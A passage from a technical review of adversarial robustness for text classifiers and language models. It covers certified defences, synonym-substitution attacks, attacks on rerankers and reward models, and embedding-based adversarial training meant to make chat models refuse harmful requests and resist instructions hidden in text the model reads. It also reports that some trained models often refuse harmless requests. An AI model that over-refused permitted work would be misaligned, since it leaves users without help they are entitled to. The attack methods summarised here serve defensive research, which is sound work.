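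An epoch of certified training takes two to four times as long as one of ordinary training, but less time than one of five-step PGD. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. The CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 89% to 81%. It reached only 86% on its training reviews, so having to resist every combination of synonyms seems to stop the model from fitting the data. A larger network didn't help.

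Giving all synonyms the same embedding would be a simpler way to guarantee robustness, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of synonyms would then merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Randomized smoothing

SAFER and RanMASK, the two voting methods in the benchmark, can give guarantees for any type of model, including BERT. They use only the model's answers to many randomly altered copies of a text, so they don't need to track ranges of values through its layers.

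RanMASK hides random words. Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them and an attacker has changed $d$. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Copies that hide every changed word are the same for the original and altered texts, so the attack can't move more than the remaining share, $\Delta$, of the votes. For a 44-word AG News text with 90% of the words hidden, about four words remain visible. If the attacker changes three words, $\Delta$ is 0.25, so a label with more than about 75% of the votes is safe. With only 5% hidden, a single changed word appears in 95% of the copies, so no guarantee is possible. RanMASK with voting scored 68.6% under TextFooler in the benchmark at this 5% setting, so a defence can score well under attack even when no guarantee is possible.

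SAFER makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each with random synonyms, and takes a vote of the model's predictions. When an attacker changes a word, the copies draw on the new word's synonym list, so the guarantee depends on how much that list overlaps with the original word's. If the lists are equally long and share 95% of their entries, an attacker who changes five words leaves at least $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the votes unaffected. Heavy overlap requires broad lists. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* argues that broad lists link unrelated words, and reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. The paper claims 76.45% certified accuracy on IMDB for its own competing method.

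A smoothing guarantee is also statistical, because the defender estimates the vote from a sample. If all 16 copies of a text get the same label, the defender can be 95% confident only that the label's true share of the vote is at least 83%. The benchmark used 16 copies on IMDB and averaged logits instead of counting votes, so its scores for SAFER are not certified accuracies.

### The Growth Bound Matrix

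The Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), which Bouri and Saoud published in July 2025, limits how steeply a model's outputs can change. For each output $F_i$ and input coordinate $x_j$, the matrix $M$ holds a number at least as large as the derivative's absolute value anywhere in the input region. A shift of $\delta$ in the embeddings then changes the output by at most

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_jM_{ij}|\delta_j|.$$

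For the neuron in the example, the entries are 2 and 1. Replacing "funny" with "comical" could change its output by up to $2\times1.0+1\times0.2=2.2$, so this bound only shows that the output stays above −1.7. GBM's bound is looser here than IBP's limit of −0.3 because GBM ignores the direction of each shift.

Training minimizes

$$(1-\beta)\,L(x,y)+\beta\sum_{i,j}M_{ij},$$

which needs neither altered texts nor a synonym list. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of model for long sequences. An epoch on IMDB with a two-way LSTM took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

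The inequality could in principle certify individual texts, but Bouri and Saoud don't report how many it certifies. The "84.3% certified robust accuracy" they claim for IMDB in their introduction is the accuracy under PSO, the wide-search attack with its own dictionary. The bound also falls short of a complete proof. For the LSTM, it covers only the last cell in each direction, although a replacement earlier in the review also changes what that cell receives. For the CNN, it leaves out the final classification layer.

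### The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor

In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues added a limit on curvature, the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT). Its entries $T_{ijk}$ bound the second derivatives of each output $F_i$. The loss becomes

$$L(x,y)+\beta\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}+\gamma\sum_{i,j,k}T_{ijk}.$$

The method applies to LSTMs and to CNNs with a smooth activation function. It has no effect on the more common ReLU CNNs, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

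Bouri and colleagues say that S-GBT gives tighter guarantees, but their published bound is

$$\sum_jM_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

The first sum is already the GBM bound, which holds for shifts of any size within the region, so adding a second sum can only loosen it. With one coordinate, a shift of 0.5, $M=2$ and $T=1$, the GBM bound is 1.0 and the published S-GBT bound is 1.125. Curvature would help if the first sum used the actual slope at the original text. If that slope were 0.3, the bound would fall to 0.275.

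### The new methods against adversarial training

Both papers compare their methods with adversarially trained models under the same named attacks. The table shows the results for CNNs, with no certified accuracies because neither paper gives any:

| Training | IMDB: clean | IMDB: genetic | IMDB: PSO | Yahoo! Answers: clean | Yahoo! Answers: genetic | Yahoo! Answers: PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
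| Ordinary | 89.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 72.6% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| ATFL | 85.0% | 66.8% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 59.6% | 58.5% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.6% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| S-GBT, as published | 79.4% | 83.0% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| S-GBT, over all texts | 79.4% | 65.9% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 57.4% |

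Like the 90.7% mentioned earlier, all the published S-GBT scores under attack leave out texts that the model misclassified before any attack. The other rows, repeated from the 2025 paper, appear to count all texts. The last row multiplies the published S-GBT scores by clean accuracy so that they count all texts too. After this adjustment, S-GBT scores below GBM in all twelve combinations of network, dataset and attack in the paper, and on Yahoo! Answers it also scores below both adversarially trained baselines.

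GBM looks better because it kept the CNN's clean accuracy. Under the genetic attack, it beat the best earlier method by 0.6 points on IMDB and 3.0 on Yahoo! Answers, but both leads are within sampling error. Its 8.4-point lead under PSO on IMDB exceeds sampling error. However, the earlier methods' scores probably come from older tests, so differences in the attack's settings could explain part of that lead.

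On IMDB, IBP and ASCC were about equally accurate under attack, but ASCC's clean accuracy was 3 points higher. On Yahoo! Answers, IBP scored lower than ASCC on every measure. With the bidirectional LSTM, its clean accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 70.7% for ASCC and 74.7% for ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore loses less clean accuracy than IBP and is similarly or more accurate under attack, but it doesn't provide IBP's proof of robustness.

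Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for BERT on IMDB, twice the 45.3% of FreeLB++. In that test, a frozen BERT supplied word vectors to a smaller network, and GBM was applied only to the smaller network. Replacing one word changes BERT's vectors for the whole text by an amount that GBM doesn't limit, so the result carries no guarantee. The comparison is also uneven, because the FreeLB++ figure matches the one in the benchmark, which placed its own limits on the attacker, and their table lists SAFER at 9.5% where the benchmark has 39.5%. Penalizing steep outputs may also lower the model's confidence, which can mislead TextFooler, and they report no temperature-corrected attack.

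### What a certificate leaves open

An IBP certificate covers only the synonyms on its list, and it doesn't show that they preserve the sentence's meaning. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight synonyms per word and removed those with low probability in the sentence under a language model. TextFooler uses up to 50 candidates per word, and a certificate for the shorter list doesn't cover the rest. The guarantee is therefore complete only if the defender knows the attacker's list. RanMASK's guarantee needs no list because it covers any replacement word, but it holds only if the attacker changes a limited number of words.

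For a developer, the choice of model may matter most. IBP's best certified result on IMDB comes from a CNN with 81% clean accuracy, while BERT trained with FreeLB++ reached 93.2% clean accuracy but has no certificate. The CNN's certified accuracy of 74.2% can't be compared with FreeLB++'s 45.3% under TextFooler, because the TextFooler attacker had a much longer list of synonyms.

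## Do the findings carry over to larger and generative language models?

Most of the experiments so far trained BERT, which has 110 million parameters, to choose one label for each text. Chat models usually have billions of parameters, and the computation in a forward-backward pass grows roughly in proportion to their number. One pass through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 73 times as much computation as one through BERT, so three-step FreeLB on such a model would take about as much computation as 220 BERT passes for each text.

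Accuracy under attack is also harder to define for generated answers than for tasks with fixed options, because two answers can share hardly any words and both be right. Users can also reword an instruction in ways that a synonym list doesn't cover, such as reordering it, splitting it or adding sentences.

Partly for these reasons, new studies often still use small models. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, for example, covers only BERT-type models. There is less evidence on larger models, and most of it comes from tasks with fixed options or numerical scores.

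### How sensitive are large models to synonyms?

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025 on reworded questions. They had one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, replace words with synonyms that suited the context. These replacements lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with nearly 16,000 questions, by 7.7 points on average. Changing the sentence structure but not the words lowered it by only 1.6 points.

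The table shows some of the results. SQuAD asks models to find an answer in a passage, and its F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The third column is calculated from the first two, assuming that guessing gives 25%:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Points lost with synonyms | Share of accuracy above guessing lost | SQuAD: F1 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
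| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 16% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 8.8 | 15% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 9.3 | 17% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | – | 4.1 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust on MMLU, based on a correlation of 0.84 between model size and accuracy points lost. But the smallest models had almost no accuracy above guessing to lose. Llama-3.2-1B did about as well as guessing before anyone changed a word. As a share of accuracy above guessing, the stronger models in the table lost less than Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models also tended to lose less on SQuAD and on a set of clinical questions.

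Some of the MMLU loss may come from damaged questions, since the rewriting changed the answer options too. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the name of his theory, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". On SQuAD, where the correct answer kept its wording in the passage, the average loss was only 3.4 points.

However, nobody picked these synonyms to cause errors, and replacements chosen for that purpose usually do more harm. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) tests six language models, comparing word pieces chosen by HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, with random ones at the same positions in the text. HotFlip's choices raised the average loss more in every model, whether they replaced 5% or 30% of the text.

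*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* reports search-based attacks on Llama 3 8B. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the model's accuracy fell from 51.8% on unmodified text to 35.0% under a simplified TextFooler and 20.4% under a simplified PWWS. The model was already weak on this task, but its size didn't stop synonym attacks from working.

Robustness guarantees require a lot of computation at this scale. *CluCERT* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to large models and uses 1,000 altered copies of each input, so certifying one answer takes about a thousand runs of the model.

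### Adversarial training of search and reward models

Text scoring models give each text a number, which avoids the problem of having no correct label. If the wrong text gets the higher number, the model has made a mistake. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* covers three kinds:

- A retriever finds passages relevant to a query in a large collection. The one in the study was BERT-sized.
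- A reranker puts the retrieved passages in a better order. This one used Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters.
- A reward model scores a chatbot's answers. This one used Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion.

The experimenters trained each model with simple edits (typing errors and moved, deleted or repeated words), HotFlip swaps, single-step PGD, inserted text, or paraphrases. A combined version used all of these except paraphrases. For most of the altered texts, training added the penalty

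$$w\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $s(x)$ is the original text's score, $s(x')$ is the altered text's score and $w$ sets the strength. If an alteration raises a passage's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty. PGD instead adds the loss on shifted embeddings, and paraphrase training penalizes any difference between the two scores.

The attack closest to synonym replacement took its words from a masked language model. It tried to make an irrelevant passage rank first, or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one, in at most 512 edits. The table gives the average number of edits needed, counting failures as 512, at medium training strength. "Ordinary" is the average score on standard tests without an attack:

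| Training | Retriever: edits | Retriever: ordinary | Reranker: edits | Reranker: ordinary | Reward model: edits | Reward model: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 33.9 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 61.5 | 48.6 | 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 38.5 | 57.4 | 115 | 62.1 | 71.4 | 63.0 |
| HotFlip | 35.2 | 56.8 | 111 | 61.5 | 76.2 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 36.2 | 58.1 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 65.8 | 63.3 |
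| Inserted text | 33.9 | 57.0 | 82.5 | 61.9 | 73.5 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 34.1 | 57.3 | 87.5 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Combined | 44.0 | 57.7 | 116 | 62.4 | 83.1 | 62.9 |

Combined training produced the largest increase in the number of edits the attack needed, about 30% for the two search models and 71% for the reward model. The attack still succeeded on 92% to 100% of texts. Performance on unattacked texts stayed within about a point of the score without adversarial training in every case, much as it did for BERT.

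Training on simple edits protected all three models better than PGD training did. PGD's perturbations were limited to a very small size, about 0.004 for the BERT-sized retriever, so its weak protection is consistent with the earlier results on small perturbations. Stronger adversarial training helped more. With HotFlip training at the highest strength, the attack needed 140 edits against the reward model and succeeded on 90% of texts, while ordinary performance fell by half a point.

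These replacements only had to fit the sentence, so they often changed its meaning. In one example, 128 swaps turned the end of a passage about trees into a muddled warning about coffee poisoning, and the passage then ranked first for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. The new passage is closer to the query, so not every successful attack exposed a model error. The study leaves out counter-fitted synonyms, so its results apply more to word replacement in general than to synonyms.

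Training against word changes or inserted text gave little protection against the other kind of attack. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the passage's score from the reranker 21.1% of the time without adversarial training, 20.1% with PGD and 21.8% with HotFlip. Training on inserted text cut this to 0.2%, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with word swaps. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* likewise describes adversarial training as strengthening a model against the kinds of attack used in training.

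A limited search can also make a defence look much better than it is. In a test with simple edits, strong training on such edits cut the attack's success rate against the retriever from 72% to 9%. With more steps and candidates, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the training and 78.0% of the time with it.

Increasing model size alone did not consistently improve robustness. In three related reward models with no adversarial training, the masked-model attack needed 111 edits at 1 billion parameters, 180 at 3 billion and 118 at 8 billion.

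The experimenters also used their reward models to train a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B. This training favors high-scoring answers, including poor ones that the reward model overrates, so it tests the reward model much as an attack would. A language model acting as judge preferred the chat model trained with the medium-strength combined reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%, a modest but statistically significant gain.

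### FreeLB on models other than BERT

The extra computation from additional passes can matter well before a model reaches billions of parameters. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to judge whether arguments are logically valid, regardless of whether their conclusions sound true. In the English task with irrelevant premises, adding FreeLB to one version of the entry's smaller model raised accuracy from 97.9% to 99.5%. Those percentages fit a test set of 190 arguments, so the gain was probably three more arguments judged correctly.

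Another version, trained without FreeLB, penalized different predictions for simple and complex wordings of the same argument and reached exactly the same scores. When Shaikh and colleagues moved to a larger model, they kept this penalty but dropped FreeLB, because its repeated passes would have multiplied the training time. The larger model got every argument right, which shows only that the faster method was enough for this task. They did not test any synonym attacks.

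The hybrid-defence paper used FreeLB with three steps as a baseline for Llama 3 8B. Its own method sends each question to one of three defences. Two of them can refuse to answer, and the third, called the geometric defence, removes the strongest shared direction from the model's internal representation of the text. The attacks mixed synonym replacement with typing errors. The table leaves out the methods that can refuse:

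| Dataset | Clean: undefended | Clean: FreeLB | Clean: geometric | Attacked: undefended | Attacked: FreeLB | Attacked: geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8% | 76.3% | 81.7% | 24.5% | 67.3% | 76.3% |
| SIQA | 52.6% | 82.1% | 80.0% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 75.5% |
| CSQA | 68.1% | 74.1% | 78.6% | 48.0% | 22.1% | 70.5% |
| HotpotQA | 44.0% | 46.8% | 79.3% | 51.0% | 43.8% | 76.3% |

SIQA and CSQA test social and everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA requires facts from more than one source. FreeLB seems to help greatly on two datasets and hurt on the other two, but neither finding is secure. Its gain of 29.5 points on clean SIQA is about eight times the largest gain that Zhu and colleagues found with BERT on any GLUE task. The paper describes all its models as fine-tuned, but a gap this large suggests that the undefended model had less task training. If so, part of FreeLB's gain would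 come from ordinary fine-tuning. On HotpotQA, the undefended model was more accurate under attack than on clean text, which shouldn't happen if both figures cover the same questions.

The settings may explain some of the harm, because the experimenters kept the FreeLB limits that Zhu and colleagues had tuned for much smaller models. In the text-scoring study, the PGD limit with the lowest clean loss was 0.00012 for the Llama model, about a thirtieth of the limit for the BERT-sized model. The FreeLB limits are more than a thousand times the Llama limit. The tasks differ, and the two papers may measure the limit differently, but a gap this large is a good reason to retune FreeLB for each model.

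The full hybrid method reached 89.4% accuracy on the attacked FEVER claims it answered. But it refused 81.1% of attacked claims, so it answered about 17% of all attacked claims correctly. FreeLB, which always answers, got 67.3% right. The geometric defence is a fairer comparison, and it beat FreeLB under attack on all four datasets.

On subjects outside the training data, FreeLB raised accuracy under attack from 27.0% to 34.2% on climate questions and from 45.0% to 45.5% on aerospace questions. The aerospace set has only 80 questions, so that gain is less than one question.

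### Embedding perturbations in chat models

Researchers have used continuous adversarial training on generative models with billions of parameters, mostly to make chat models refuse harmful requests. Refusing harmful requests is a different outcome from resisting synonym replacement. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still misread a film review when "funny" is replaced with "laughable".

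*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* describes a method called CAT for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. It gets round the lack of a single label by fixing one safe answer, "Sorry, I can't do that", for every harmful request. For a harmful request $x$ with safe answer $y$ and unsafe answer $\hat y$, training minimizes

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

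The perturbation $\delta$ shifts the request's embeddings to make the unsafe answer more likely. The first term raises the probability of the safe answer, the second lowers the probability of the unsafe one, and the third trains on ordinary conversations $(x_u,y_u)$ so the model stays useful. A variant called CAPO instead compares the model with its original version and needs no ordinary conversations.

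CAT computes each perturbation in ten ascent steps. An earlier method, R2D2, searches for real altered text, which takes about 128 times as much computation per example and 299 times as much over the whole training run. CAT still takes more computation than ordinary training, at 11 passes for each harmful request.

The measured effect on usefulness depended on whether the test included the formatting that a chat model normally receives with each message. Earlier tests of R2D2 had left it out. With the formatting, R2D2's model often refused harmless requests, while models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer. The evidence on safety comes from only 40 harmful requests, so an attack that fails on all of them could still have a true success rate as high as 7%.

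Later work has tried to explain or improve the method. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real altered texts and has a similar running time. According to the text-scoring study, MixAT often makes models less useful. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied a simplified model, a linear transformer that learns a regression task from examples in the prompt. They proved that an upper limit on its error under attack falls as the training perturbations grow. This supports the idea but does not settle how real chat models behave.

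Embedding training doesn't always beat training on fixed texts. *SecPO* (2026) reports six versions of it for Llama-3.1-8B, as a defence against instructions hidden in text that the model reads. These versions train ten extra vectors placed in the input instead of shifting the embeddings of existing words. Attacks succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed texts. In one version, increasing the steps from five to ten lowered the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%. But accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 83.0% to 69.7% on school mathematics problems.
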